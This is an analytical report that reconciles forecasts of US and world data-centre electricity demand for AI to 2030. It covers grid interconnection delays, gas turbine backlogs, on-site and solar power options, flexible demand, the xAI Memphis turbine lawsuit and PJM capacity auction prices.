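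Percentages need checking too, because they depend on the forecast for total electricity use. The IEA's 950 TWh is about 2.8% of its world total for 2030, and data centres would account for about 9% of the growth in world electricity use between 2025 and 2030. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) forecasts world data-centre demand of 2,354 TWh in 2035 and gives this as 7% of all electricity. That implies a world total of about 33,600 TWh, which is about what the IEA expects for 2030. If world use kept growing at the IEA's 3.6% a year until 2035, 2,354 TWh would be about 6%. The forecasts differ much more on the amount, since 2,354 TWh is nearly double the roughly 1,200 TWh in the central case of the IEA's 2025 report.

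### Putting two forecasts into the same unit

EPRI and Epoch AI forecast at least 50 GW of AI capacity in the US by 2030. The IEA forecasts that data centres worldwide will use 950 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 108 GW. To compare the two forecasts, a reader has to adjust for region, AI's share of data-centre demand, and load factor, which is the average draw divided by the capacity.

In its 2025 report, the IEA projected that US data centres would use about 240 TWh more electricity in 2030 than the 183 TWh they used in 2024. The US would then account for about 45% of data-centre electricity use worldwide.

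AI's share takes a little algebra. Slides on the April 2026 report, which Natalie Kauf of the IEA presented that June, show AI-optimised data centres using three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, and conventional ones 40% more. If *a* is what the AI sites used in 2025 and *c* what the conventional ones used, then

*a* + *c* = 485 and 3*a* + 1.4*c* = 950.

The growth figures imply that AI sites used about 170 TWh in 2025 and will use about 510 TWh, or 54% of the total, in 2030. Because the growth figures are rounded, the 2025 figure could be about 140 to 185 TWh. Even the low end is well above the 93 TWh that follows from attributing 15% of data-centre electricity to AI in 2024. The most likely explanation is that the IEA counts everything at an AI-focused site, including ordinary servers and non-AI work, though the 15% share may also have been too low.

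| Step | 2030 figure |
|---|---|
| IEA: world, all data centres | 950 TWh, or 108 GW on average |
| US only, at 45% | 428 TWh, or 49 GW on average |
| AI-focused sites only, at 54% | 230 TWh, or 26 GW on average |
| Capacity needed at a load factor of 70% | 38 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI: US AI capacity | 50 GW or more |

Restricting the IEA figure to the US lowers it by 59 GW, and restricting it to AI lowers it by another 23 GW. Converting average draw to capacity adds back about 11 GW. These adjustments take the IEA forecast from more than twice the other forecast to about a quarter below it.

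The remaining 12 GW may not reflect a disagreement either. The calculation applies the US's 45% share of all data centres to AI sites, but its real share of AI is probably larger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that about three-quarters of the computing performance in its data was in the US. A 60% share would raise the IEA figure to 50 GW. The expert survey gives a similar result. If the US uses about 4,700 TWh in 2030, 7.4% of that is about 350 TWh, which needs 57 GW of capacity at a 70% load factor.

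Load factor, the average share of capacity that data centres draw, needs care because forecasters disagree on it. Lawrence Berkeley assumed 50% when it converted its 325–580 TWh into 74–132 GW. At 70%, the same electricity would need only 53–95 GW. BloombergNEF's figures imply a load factor of 55–60%. It puts capacity at 47 GW at the end of 2025 and 118 GW in 2030, and TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) reports its estimates that data centres use 5.9% of US electricity now and will use 12% in 2030. BloombergNEF's 118 GW therefore corresponds to roughly 560 TWh, about a third more than the IEA's US figure of 423 TWh. Both organisations count all US data centres, so the gap reflects a real difference of opinion.

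### Disagreement about the present

Forecasters also start from different estimates of current consumption. For US data centres in 2025, the highest estimate is 1.7 times the lowest. S&P Global's report puts consumption at 366 TWh, while BloombergNEF's 5.9% share is about 250 TWh. The IEA's figure of 183 TWh for 2024 would rise to about 214 TWh in 2025 if US consumption grew at the world rate of 17%.

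S&P Global forecasts that US data centres will use 728 TWh in 2030, and the IEA forecasts about 423 TWh, the same ratio as in their estimates for 2025. Both expect consumption to double over those five years, so nearly all of the difference between their forecasts comes from their 2025 estimates. Averaging the forecasts would mix two definitions of data-centre demand rather than balance optimistic and pessimistic views of its growth. Some of the difference is cryptocurrency mining, which S&P Global includes in its capacity figures.

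Dividing each forecast by the same forecaster's figure for 2025 avoids much of this problem. By that measure, BloombergNEF forecasts faster growth than the other two, with US capacity growing 2.5-fold by 2030. According to Utility Dive, S&P Global now forecasts even faster growth, to more than 180 GW in 2030, or 2.8 times its latest figure for 2025. The 180 GW is very unlikely to come from the same forecast as the 728 TWh, because together they would imply a load factor of only 46%.

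### How past forecasts turned out

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that half of the US electric grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. They estimated that the internet already used 8% of US electricity. Jonathan Koomey, then at Lawrence Berkeley, and his colleagues checked the assumptions and found that estimate about eight times too high. One error was allowing about 1,000 watts for a personal computer and its accessories, when a typical computer and monitor drew about 150. Huber and Mills then multiplied by tens of millions of computers and assumed that the growth of the internet boom would continue. In 2010, after the decade had passed, data centres used about 2% of US electricity.

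Later forecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that data centres' electricity consumption could nearly double in five years, to more than 100 TWh in 2011. Koomey found that it grew by only about 36% between 2005 and 2010, because of the recession and software that let one server do the work of several. Growth then nearly stopped. Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the computing done in the world's data centres rose more than sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by 6%. Forecasters who extended trends in internet traffic missed this. In 2015 Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler published a worst case in which communication technology, including networks and devices, would use 51% of the world's electricity by 2030; data centres alone used 1.7% in 2025.

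Since the AI boom began, forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction, by being too low. US capacity at the end of 2025 was 16% higher than BloombergNEF had forecast, and almost every region had more than the firm expected. For Texas, BloombergNEF had forecast 7.4 GW and now estimates 8.9 GW. S&P Global's forecast was too low even six months ahead. In June 2025 it expected US data centres to need 58 GW by the end of that year, but the actual figure was 64.4 GW, 11% higher (S&P Global, 2026).

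The IEA's forecast did better in its first year. It had demand rising from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, or 14.7% a year. At that rate, demand would have been 476 TWh in 2025. The IEA now estimates 485 TWh, only 2% more, and describes the year's growth of 17% as in line with its projections. This is a fairly weak test, because it covers one year of six and the 2025 estimate comes from the IEA's own modelling.

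The IEA expects growth in electricity consumption at AI-focused data centres to slow. Consumption at these sites grew by 50% in 2025, but a tripling by 2030 means average growth of only 25% a year. If it grows by 50% again in 2026, it can grow by only 19% a year after that without exceeding the forecast. The IEA expects a slowdown because shortages along the whole supply chain make the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. It also thinks growth could be stronger after 2030, once suppliers have expanded. Its forecast of 950 TWh for 2030 therefore partly reflects limits on supply, and treating that figure as what AI companies want and then subtracting for shortages would count the shortages twice.

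### Duplicate and speculative requests

By one count, data centres were seeking 143.5 GW of connections from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid. Total demand on that grid peaked at 85.5 GW in August 2023, a record at the time. S&P Global expects data centres in Texas to draw 13.5 GW in 2026, less than a tenth of the amount requested. The requests also exceed BloombergNEF's forecast of data-centre demand for the entire US in 2030.

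Most of this excess doesn't require dishonesty. Suppose an AI company wants 1 GW and invites four developers to compete for the contract. Each developer applies for 1 GW at two sites, in case one falls through. Grid operators then have 8 GW of requests for 1 GW of computers, and only one of the eight projects can go ahead, though any of them might have. Other applicants have no customer and hope to sell the site once it has a place in the queue. Where applying is cheap, a place in the queue is worth having even if the project is unlikely to be built.

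Ohio Power's list of requests from large customers fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW after it introduced a special tariff for them, according to BloombergNEF. Policies of this type make applicants put money at risk through application fees, deposits or a minimum bill that they owe whether or not they use the power. Some of the withdrawn projects may have been real ones that moved to another state, so the drop doesn't measure speculation exactly. If Texas's requests shrank in the same proportion, about 62 GW would remain, still more than BloombergNEF's figure for all US data centres in 2025.

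The UK is in a similar position to Texas. The 140 data centres proposed there could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

BloombergNEF's findings on the developers of the largest US projects give forecasters reason to be cautious about real proposals as well as duplicates. Companies that have never built a data centre announced 52 of the 100 largest projects, totalling 87 GW. The median project among those 100 was 8.7 times the size of the largest its developer had completed. Developers outside the four biggest cloud companies take an average of 8.4 years to plan and build a project, and at that pace one started now would open in 2035.

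### Checking a forecast against the supply of chips

A handful of companies make nearly all the chips that AI data centres need, so chip output can be used to check forecasts of electricity demand without relying on announcements. This avoids counting a project more than once when its developer applies for the same gigawatt in several places, because each chip can be installed in only one.

The full-load power of all AI chips sold to date, including cooling, probably grew by 17 to 27 GW in the first eleven months of 2026. At that pace, filling the 143.5 GW queue in Texas would take the whole world's output of AI chips for five to eight years. Output is rising, so it would take less time than that, but no plausible increase would let Texas fill its queue by 2030 while other places also got chips.

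BloombergNEF's own forecast easily passes the same check. Growing from 47 GW to 118 GW means adding about 14 GW a year for all kinds of computing. Even if every new site were for AI, that would take only between half and three-quarters of the chips made each year at the 2026 pace.

BloombergNEF started with a forecast of AI chip sales and estimated how much capacity the chips would need. If chip sales were the only limit, the world would add as much as 325 GW between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW in the US. The US figure is 63 GW more than BloombergNEF expects developers to have there by 2033, and the true gap is larger because the chip scenario counts only AI servers. BloombergNEF says the gap could close if owners replaced old chips sooner, more chips went to other countries, customers bought fewer chips, or developers built faster than anyone has before.

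The chip check also has weaknesses, because forecasts of chip sales are extrapolations after the first two or three years. They also depend on the supply of components such as memory, which is currently short, and on whether buyers can still raise the money to buy chips.

### Are the forecasts too high or too low?

Koomey and Masanet have argued for years that forecasters exaggerate computing's electricity use by extrapolating from short bursts of growth and relying on old data. Amory Lovins, a co-founder of the energy research organisation RMI, made a similar argument about AI in 2025, warning that utilities could build power plants for demand that never arrives and leave other customers to pay for them. All three argue that efficiency has repeatedly improved faster than forecasters assumed. High forecasts also benefit some companies. Many utilities earn a regulated return on what they build,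 equipment makers sell more when customers fear a shortage, and developers with large pipelines find it easier to attract investors.

The sceptics' case is very strong against queue totals and extrapolations of ten years or more, but much weaker against the careful forecasts for 2030. Koomey and Masanet, two of the best-known sceptics, co-wrote the Lawrence Berkeley report, which gives a range of 325–580 TWh by 2028. Reaching that range would require US data-centre consumption to grow by about 15–33% a year from 2024. The server-room savings that kept demand flat in the 2010s are also mostly used up.

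One argument that forecasts are too low is that BloombergNEF and S&P Global both underestimated 2025 demand and have since raised their forecasts. Some other forecasters also expect more growth than BloombergNEF does. Bank of America's analysts, for example, think data centres could add about 125 GW of US load over five years, according to Utility Dive, compared with the 71 GW that BloombergNEF expects.

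The amount of hardware already running is better evidence than any of these forecasts. AI's average draw in late 2026 was probably 30–40 GW. The IEA's April forecast has AI-focused sites averaging about 58 GW in 2030. For that to be right, growth in AI's draw would have to slow to 11–21% a year from now on, from 50% or more in each of the past two years. A slowdown of that size could happen if financing dried up or the supply of power and memory hardly improved, but it shouldn't be the central case without a reason like these to expect it.

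If AI's power draw instead grew from late 2026 at 25% a year, the average rate in the IEA's forecast, it would reach 65–87 GW by mid-2030. Adding the IEA's figure for conventional data centres gives a world total of 1,000 to 1,200 TWh a year. The IEA's November figure is at the bottom of that range. If AI's draw grew at 35% a year, the total would be around 1,300 TWh, still far below what the connection queues imply.

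## Estimating how much new power can be delivered, and when

BloombergNEF expects US data centres to add 71 GW of capacity between the end of 2025 and the end of 2030. Factories can probably make most of the generators this would take, but data centres can't use them until they are delivered and any power lines they need are in place. A forecast therefore needs to cover how long each source of power takes to arrive and how much of its power a site can rely on.

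### How a new site connects to the grid

A new power plant or large customer changes how electricity flows over lines many kilometres away, so grid operators study each one before letting it connect. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes the process, which is similar on all the large US grids.

The developer applies and joins a queue, which the operator works through roughly in order of arrival. In a system impact study, the operator adds the project to a computer model of the grid at peak demand, looks for equipment that would overload, and estimates the cost of upgrading it. The developer can accept that cost or withdraw, and almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point. If the developer stays, the operator works out how to physically connect the project and quotes another price. The two sides then sign an interconnection agreement,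 and the utility starts building the upgrades.

Power plants that signed agreements in 2023 had waited a median of 34 months since applying. The median for the whole process that year, including construction, was 55 months, up from less than 20 in 2005. Studies and negotiation therefore took roughly three years and construction a little under two, although the two medians come from different groups of projects.

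The studies take so long partly because each one depends on the projects ahead of it in the queue. If an earlier project that was going to pay for a new line withdraws, the operator may have to redo the later studies without that line. This happens often because developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have made since 2000. In one extreme case, a restudy raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was running. Many operators now study projects in groups, which reduces restudies, but the backlog has kept growing.

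Construction is slow because equipment is scarce. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) reports that lead times for transformers had reached two to five years by mid-2024, up from less than one year in 2020. High-voltage circuit breakers had lead times of almost three years.

### Waiting times for power plants and for data centres

Power plants and data centres wait in separate queues to connect to the grid, but articles about AI often use the power-plant figures for both. The figures for power plants are much better. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US plants that opened in 2025 took a median of five years from application to operation, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*.

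Most of the evidence on how long data centres wait for power comes from individual utilities. CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* (2025) reports that in early 2025 the utility in Northern Virginia, which has the country's largest cluster of data centres, quoted a wait of more than seven years for a site above 100 MW. Norris and colleagues cite utilities with delays of up to seven to ten years. These waits are in crowded areas, and a developer who can choose between states will usually find a shorter one. Companies typically ask for power within about two years. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that she expects 50–60% of projects to miss their target of one to two years.

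Delays for power plants eventually affect data centres too, because a utility needs enough generation to serve a new customer. In 2025, PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states, couldn't buy enough future capacity to meet its projected demand. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that PJM's July 2026 auction attracted only about 525 MW of new resources for 2028–29, while its demand forecast for that year had risen by about 2 GW. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, forecasts a shortage in the summer of 2028. Calvin Butler, the head of the utility company Exelon, has warned of rolling blackouts in some regions as soon as 2027.

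Blackouts are probably a smaller risk to AI than data centres having to wait for a connection or accept one that the utility can interrupt. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that utilities generally don't connect customers they can't serve reliably. The warnings also depend on demand forecasts, some of which include data centres that nobody will build.

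### The alternatives to waiting

A developer who doesn't want to wait can generate power on site. The table compares the main options for a large US data centre. Most of the cost estimates come from Newkirk and colleagues. The grid price excludes the cost of upgrades.

| Option | Typical wait | Cost per kWh | Reliability | Likely amount by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 2.5–5 years; over 7 in Northern Virginia | 5.5–18.5 cents | High | Most new supply |
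| Large gas turbines | 3–4 years; 5–7 for some new orders | 10–15 cents at about 300 MW | High, with spare units | Tens of GW, mostly on the grid |
| Small gas turbines | 1.5–2 years; less if rented | 25–30 cents at 10–20 MW | High, with spare units | Part of 15–27 GW of on-site gas |
| Off-grid solar with batteries | 2 years | 21–61 cents | 99% by design | Probably a few GW |

Other sources will add little before 2030. Small modular reactors are unlikely to have a mature supply chain by then, and only a limited number of closed nuclear plants can restart. Geothermal companies promise hundreds of megawatts by 2028 and could plausibly add 40 GW by 2035, according to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025). Newkirk and colleagues suggest fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of a turbine, as backup for solar sites,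 but do not estimate their cost. Google is exploring solar-powered data centres in orbit, but a forecast for 2030 should count them as zero.

On-site gas gets the most attention, but the IEA is more cautious about it than many developers are. It calculates that a site supplying its own gas power needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, or 1.3–1.7 GW for a 1 GW data centre. An isolated data centre needs its own spare turbines to cover repairs, breakdowns and sudden swings in its load, whereas a grid's spare plants are shared among millions of customers.

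The IEA expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the US. If that range is the generators' capacity, they could support about 9–21 GW of demand. Only about a fifth of the projects that the IEA tracks by satellite had started clearing land or building.

### Turbine orders and factory plans

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi make roughly 85% of the world's gas turbines. All three are expanding production capacity, but orders have grown faster.

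| Maker | Orders waiting, mid-2026 | Planned output | Time to clear the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW | 20 GW a year by 2026, 24 GW by 2028 | About 5 years |
| Siemens Energy | Nearly 70 GW | 22 GW a year to 2027, over 30 GW from 2028 | Just under 3 years |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW, large turbines only | Double its earlier capacity | Unknown |

GE Vernova's own sales dates support the estimate for the company. In July it was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy booked 15 GW of orders in a single quarter (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). That is 60 GW a year, about twice what it plans to make in 2028, so its waiting time will get longer unless orders slow. The Mitsubishi figures come from *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog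 reaches 35 GW* (Penrod, 2026).

More gas turbines are on the way. The Italian manufacturer Ansaldo has returned to the US market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*), and Siemens Energy expects that high demand could last until 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). But high prices don't guarantee that investors will build enough power plants. In the model by Crosier and colleagues, each new plant lowers the price its owner gets for electricity from all its existing plants, so a profit-seeking owner can stop building while demand is still growing.

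In December 2025 Epoch AI argued that power shortages would probably delay US data centres by months rather than years. It noted that GE Vernova and Siemens Energy alone planned to make more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030, and that AI companies could outbid other buyers. GE Vernova's backlog then ran into 2028, but by July 2026 the company was selling delivery dates in 2031. This weakens Epoch AI's argument for buyers who haven't reserved a turbine. AI companies can still buy other customers' places in the queue, but those customers then face the delay.

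### What a year's delay costs

Newkirk and colleagues put a price on waiting. They compare ways of powering a data centre by adding the value of lost computing to the ordinary cost of energy:

adjusted cost per kWh = (cost of building and running the power supply + value of computing lost while waiting) ÷ electricity delivered

They discount future costs and electricity at 7% a year. The lost computing is the number of chips, times the hours they wait, times the price of renting a chip for an hour. With 100,000 H100s at $2.40 an hour, one year's delay costs

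100,000 × 8,760 × $2.40 ≈ $2.1 billion,

or about $175 million a month.

A site of this size in West Texas would use about 0.94 TWh a year. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that off-grid solar with batteries would cost 27 cents per kWh there, compared with 5.5 cents for grid power in Houston. Choosing solar would therefore add about $200 million to the site's annual power bill. Over 25 years, discounted at 7%, the extra cost has a present value of about $2.4 billion. The grid is still slightly cheaper overall if solar opens the site one year sooner, but solar is clearly cheaper if it opens the site two years sooner.

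The full model gives a similar pattern across the country. Its build times are two years for solar with batteries, about four years for gas, and 2.5 to 5 years for a grid connection, depending on the state. With these times, solar with batteries has the lowest adjusted cost in 85% of US locations. The grid has the lowest in the other 15%, including East Texas and Georgia, where power is cheap and the wait for a connection is about three years. If gas plants take three years instead of four, solar with batteries has the lowest adjusted cost in 55% of locations, gas in 35%, and the grid in 9%.

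The winning solar design keeps the whole site on direct current, which solar panels, batteries and chips all use. This avoids the equipment needed to convert to and from the alternating current used by the grid and most buildings, and it lowers the cost of solar power by 18% on average. Weather affects the cost more. A site in Colorado and one in Northern California get nearly the same sunlight over a year, but power costs 21 cents in Colorado and 61 cents in California because the California site has much longer foggy spells.

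The 85% figure probably overstates the case for solar. The model assumes that developers can get enough land without delay, and that suppliers can deliver direct-current equipment that nobody has yet tested together at more than 100 MW. Newkirk and colleagues took the grid waits from power-plant queues, the best data available. The model also gives small gas turbines, which many companies have chosen, the same delivery time as large ones, although Epoch AI cites 18 to 24 months from order to operation for small units.

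The value of lost computing is also uncertain. Newkirk and colleagues call their estimate of $2.40 per chip-hour a minimum for companies training leading models, which may value their chips more highly. But they calculate the loss as if a late data centre's chips sat idle. A company that hasn't bought the chips yet, or can install them elsewhere, loses much less, and may get better chips by waiting. Even so, solar beats the grid in half of all locations if a chip-hour is worth only $1.61, so the value would have to be well below the estimate before waiting for cheap power made sense in most places.

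### How xAI powered Colossus

When xAI's first Memphis data centre opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. Works in Progress reports that the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines rather than wait for a larger connection, and that it planned to keep them as backup after the utility finished its upgrades.

The company did the same on a larger scale for Colossus 2. The data centre is in Memphis, but most of its power comes from a plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines wouldn't need air permits, because each one sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The company installed them between August and December. Simon (2026) reports in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* that thermal images from a drone showed them running.

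The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint counted at least 27 turbines with a capacity of 495 MW. The complaint estimated that they could emit roughly 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. By July, state regulators had counted 69 turbines, and the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 MW, Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. A later allegation puts emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, according to *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* in Tom's Hardware. Scaling the original nitrogen oxide estimate to the plant's new capacity gives about the same figure.

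People living nearby told Gaffney about a constant drone that keeps their children awake, despite a $7 million sound wall.

The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting down the plant would threaten AI innovation and national security. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's own request, ruling that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the court doesn't have to follow the state regulator's view. She has not yet decided whether the company broke the law.

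The possible fines are much smaller than the revenue the computing could bring in. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation, a year of maximum fines would total about $1.2 billion. Gaffney cites an estimate by the energy-data firm Cleanview that AI data centres can earn $10–12 million a year per megawatt, so 495 MW could bring in $5–6 billion a year. An order to install pollution controls or switch off turbines would threaten the company's plans more than the fines would.

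The site may also have little power to spare. Epoch AI estimates that it had 1,246 MW of IT equipment by the end of November 2026. At the usual multiplier of 1.4, that equipment would need about 1.7 GW at peak, which is nearly the plant's July capacity. The IEA's range implies that a reliable site would need at least 2.3 GW of turbines. SpaceXAI must either have added supply since July or be running with little spare capacity.

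### Flexible demand

Grids have enough power plants to meet the year's highest peak in demand, so many of those plants stand idle most of the time. A data centre that cuts its draw during peaks could use this spare capacity without waiting for new plants. Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that US grids could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%.

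The estimate uses nine years of hourly demand data for 22 grid areas, which cover 95% of US peak demand. For each area, the researchers took the highest summer and winter peaks on record as the limit of what the grid could serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted any demand above the limit as electricity the new users would have to give up:

share given up = sum over all hours of max(0, *D* + *L* − *P*) ÷ (8,760 × *L*),

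where *D* is existing demand in that hour, *L* is the new load and *P* is the seasonal peak. Suppose a grid has a record peak of 100 GW and adds 10 GW of data centres. When other customers use 85 GW, the data centres run normally. When other customers use 96 GW, the data centres have to cut 6 GW. The researchers raised *L* in each area until the average share given up reached 0.25%, then added the areas together.

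A full shutdown for 0.25% of the year would last 22 hours. Because most cuts are partial, the study spreads them over about 85 hours a year, in events averaging 1.7 hours. In 88% of those hours, the data centres keep at least half their power. If they gave up 1% of their electricity, the grids could take 126 GW.

At $2.40 per chip-hour, losing 0.25% of a year's computing costs about $53 per chip, while waiting a year for a connection costs about $21,000. Batteries could cover many of the cuts in grid power without slowing the computers. The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030, mainly to smooth out swings in their own load.

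Companies have started to try this. Google has agreed to flexible arrangements in Indiana and Tennessee, and it had already reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in several regions. EPRI is running demonstrations in working electricity markets. Emerald AI, a start-up whose software controls data centres' power use, is working with Oracle and Nvidia. Its chief executive, Varun Sivaram, has a commercial interest in the idea, and he wrote CFR's enthusiastic account of the Duke study.

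None of this comes close to 76 GW, and the estimate leaves out several things that would reduce it. Norris and colleagues did not model transmission lines, so a grid could have enough power plants but be unable to deliver the electricity to a particular site. They also assumed that a grid can supply as much in spring and autumn, when operators take plants offline for repairs, as at its summer or winter peak. New factories and electric vehicles will use some of the same spare capacity. The 0.25% is an average over nine years, so data centres would have to cut more in a year of extreme weather. Norris and colleagues warn against concluding that the country can do without new plants and lines.

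The spare capacity isn't always where developers want it. The study finds 13.3 GW in PJM's area but only 6.5 GW in ERCOT's, which is less than a twentieth of what data centres have requested there.

Grid operators and companies also disagree about who should have to be flexible. PJM proposed letting data centres avoid some charges if they agreed to have their power cut first in emergencies, and making cuts compulsory if too few volunteered. Data-centre companies objected that existing customers would face no such duty, and utilities argued that PJM lacked the authority. Texas has more experience with conditional connections. Its grid operator, ERCOT, lets power plants connect before the utility has finished the upgrades, provided they reduce output when lines are full, and its queue moves faster than any other US grid operator's.

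### The war in Iran

The war in Iran that began in late February 2026 has affected power for AI far more in some regions than in others. It largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG), and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). The 20% figure applies only to LNG, although the World Economic Forum (2026) describes it as a share of all natural gas.

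Gas provides about 40% of the electricity for US data centres, according to an IEA figure in The Star's *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two* (2026). US gas prices had barely moved by April despite the war, because the country produces more gas than it uses and its export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers couldn't bid for more of it. In Europe and Asia, expensive gas is unlikely to shut existing data centres, since their owners have already paid for the chips. It could stop new ones from being built if it raises their total costs by 10–20%.

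Iranian attacks hit Oracle and Amazon data centres in the Gulf states, and Iran threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site for OpenAI planned to start at more than 1 GW and eventually reach 5 GW. The Middle East Institute expects Gulf governments to keep building because they see AI as central to their economies. Epoch AI doubts that the region would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres. If some Gulf projects move to the US, they will join the existing queues for turbines and grid connections.

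### From nameplate capacity to dependable power for AI

Announcements about new power usually give nameplate capacity, the most a plant can produce under ideal conditions. Estimating how much of that power AI can count on requires several adjustments, which the table shows for US supply added from 2027 to the end of 2030.

| Source | Headline capacity | Dependable power | For data centres | For AI |
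|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site gas | 21 GW | 14 GW | 14 GW | 14 GW |
| Gas plants on the grid | 40 GW | 32 GW | 16 GW | 12 GW |
| Solar on the grid | 160 GW | 32 GW | 16 GW | 12 GW |
| Flexible demand | 76 GW | 19 GW | 19 GW | 14 GW |
| Total | 297 GW | 97 GW | 65 GW | 52 GW |

The on-site figure is the middle of the IEA's range, divided by 1.5 to allow for spare turbines. For the grid, the big three turbine makers could deliver about 185 GW worldwide from 2027 to 2029, if Mitsubishi clears its backlog by then. Most turbines delivered in 2030 would start running too late to count. If US buyers keep their recent share of each company's sales, they would get about 50 GW. The table assumes that 10 GW of this goes to on-site plants and that solar additions continue at their 2024 rate of 40 GW a year.

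Epoch AI counts about 80% of gas capacity and 20% of solar capacity as dependable. Gramlich estimates that data centres cause about half of the growth in US electricity demand, so they get half of the new grid supply in the table. The IEA's projections imply that AI accounts for nearly three-quarters of the growth in data centres' electricity use, and the table applies that share to everything except on-site gas. The table also assumes that developers will use only a quarter of the Duke estimate by 2030. That share is a guess, and it is the least certain number in the table.

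The total for AI falls to about 32 GW under less favourable assumptions, including the bottom of the IEA's range and a tenth of the Duke estimate. It rises to about 82 GW with the top of the range and half of the Duke estimate. Plant closures would lower all three totals, and new grid batteries would raise them.

The world had roughly 50 GW of AI capacity in late 2026. If the US builds 60% of new capacity, an extra 52 GW there would let world capacity grow by about 29% a year until the end of 2030. The low case allows 20% a year and the high case 39%. Power supply can therefore probably support the 25% annual growth in the IEA's forecast, but 35% would require flexible demand or on-site generation to grow well beyond the central case.

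## Allowing for electricity prices, local opposition and regulation

The US could probably supply dependable power for about 52 GW of new AI capacity between 2027 and the end of 2030, but only if towns, states and regulators let companies build. Many residents object, and higher electricity bills are one of their main worries. Data centres can raise or lower other customers' bills, and the best-known studies seem to contradict one another.

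### How a data centre changes other customers' bills

Much of a utility's cost is fixed, because it has to pay for its power plants and lines however much electricity it sells. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so its fixed cost is 10 cents per kWh. A data centre then starts buying 1 TWh a year, about as much as a site with 100,000 H100s uses. If the utility can serve it with existing equipment, the same $1 billion is spread over 11 TWh and the fixed cost falls to 9.1 cents per kWh. If the utility has to spend another $200 million a year on new plants and lines, the fixed cost rises to 10.9 cents. It stays at 10 cents if the extra spending is $100 million a year, which is 10 cents for each kWh the data centre buys.

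In that example everyone pays the same rate. A regulator can instead make the data centre pay for whatever the utility builds to serve it, which protects other customers. A utility can also shift costs from a large customer to the others. Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025) describes a lawsuit over a discount that Duke Energy, a utility in the Carolinas, offered one of its largest customers. Duke planned to recover the money from its other customers, in effect a $325 million subsidy.

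Data centres can also raise the market price of power, even for customers who live far from one. This has happened on a large scale in PJM's 13 states.

### PJM's capacity auctions

A capacity auction pays power plants to be available in a future year, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. PJM forecasts peak demand, adds a reserve, and accepts offers, starting with the cheapest, until it has enough capacity. The last offer it accepts sets the price for every accepted offer.

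A small change in demand can therefore have a large effect on the total cost. Suppose 99 GW of capacity is offered at $30 per megawatt per day or less, and the next offer is $270. Buying 99 GW costs $1.1 billion for the year, but buying 100 GW raises the price paid to every plant to $270 and the total to $9.9 billion.

The capacity price also jumped in PJM's auction for the year beginning June 2025, from $28.92 to $269.92, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The total cost rose from $2.2 billion to the $14.7 billion given in PJM's *2025/26 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024).

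Prices have stayed high since, and a temporary cap has kept them from going higher. Utility Dive reports an estimate that the next auction would have cost $3.2 billion more without it. In the latest auction, whose results PJM (2026) announced in July, the price reached the cap of $325:

138,318 MW × $325 × 365 days ≈ $16.4 billion.

Even at that price, PJM fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability target for 2028–29. Customers won't pay the full $16.4 billion, because some of their suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts at other prices. The next auction, due in December 2026, is the last of the four that the cap covers.

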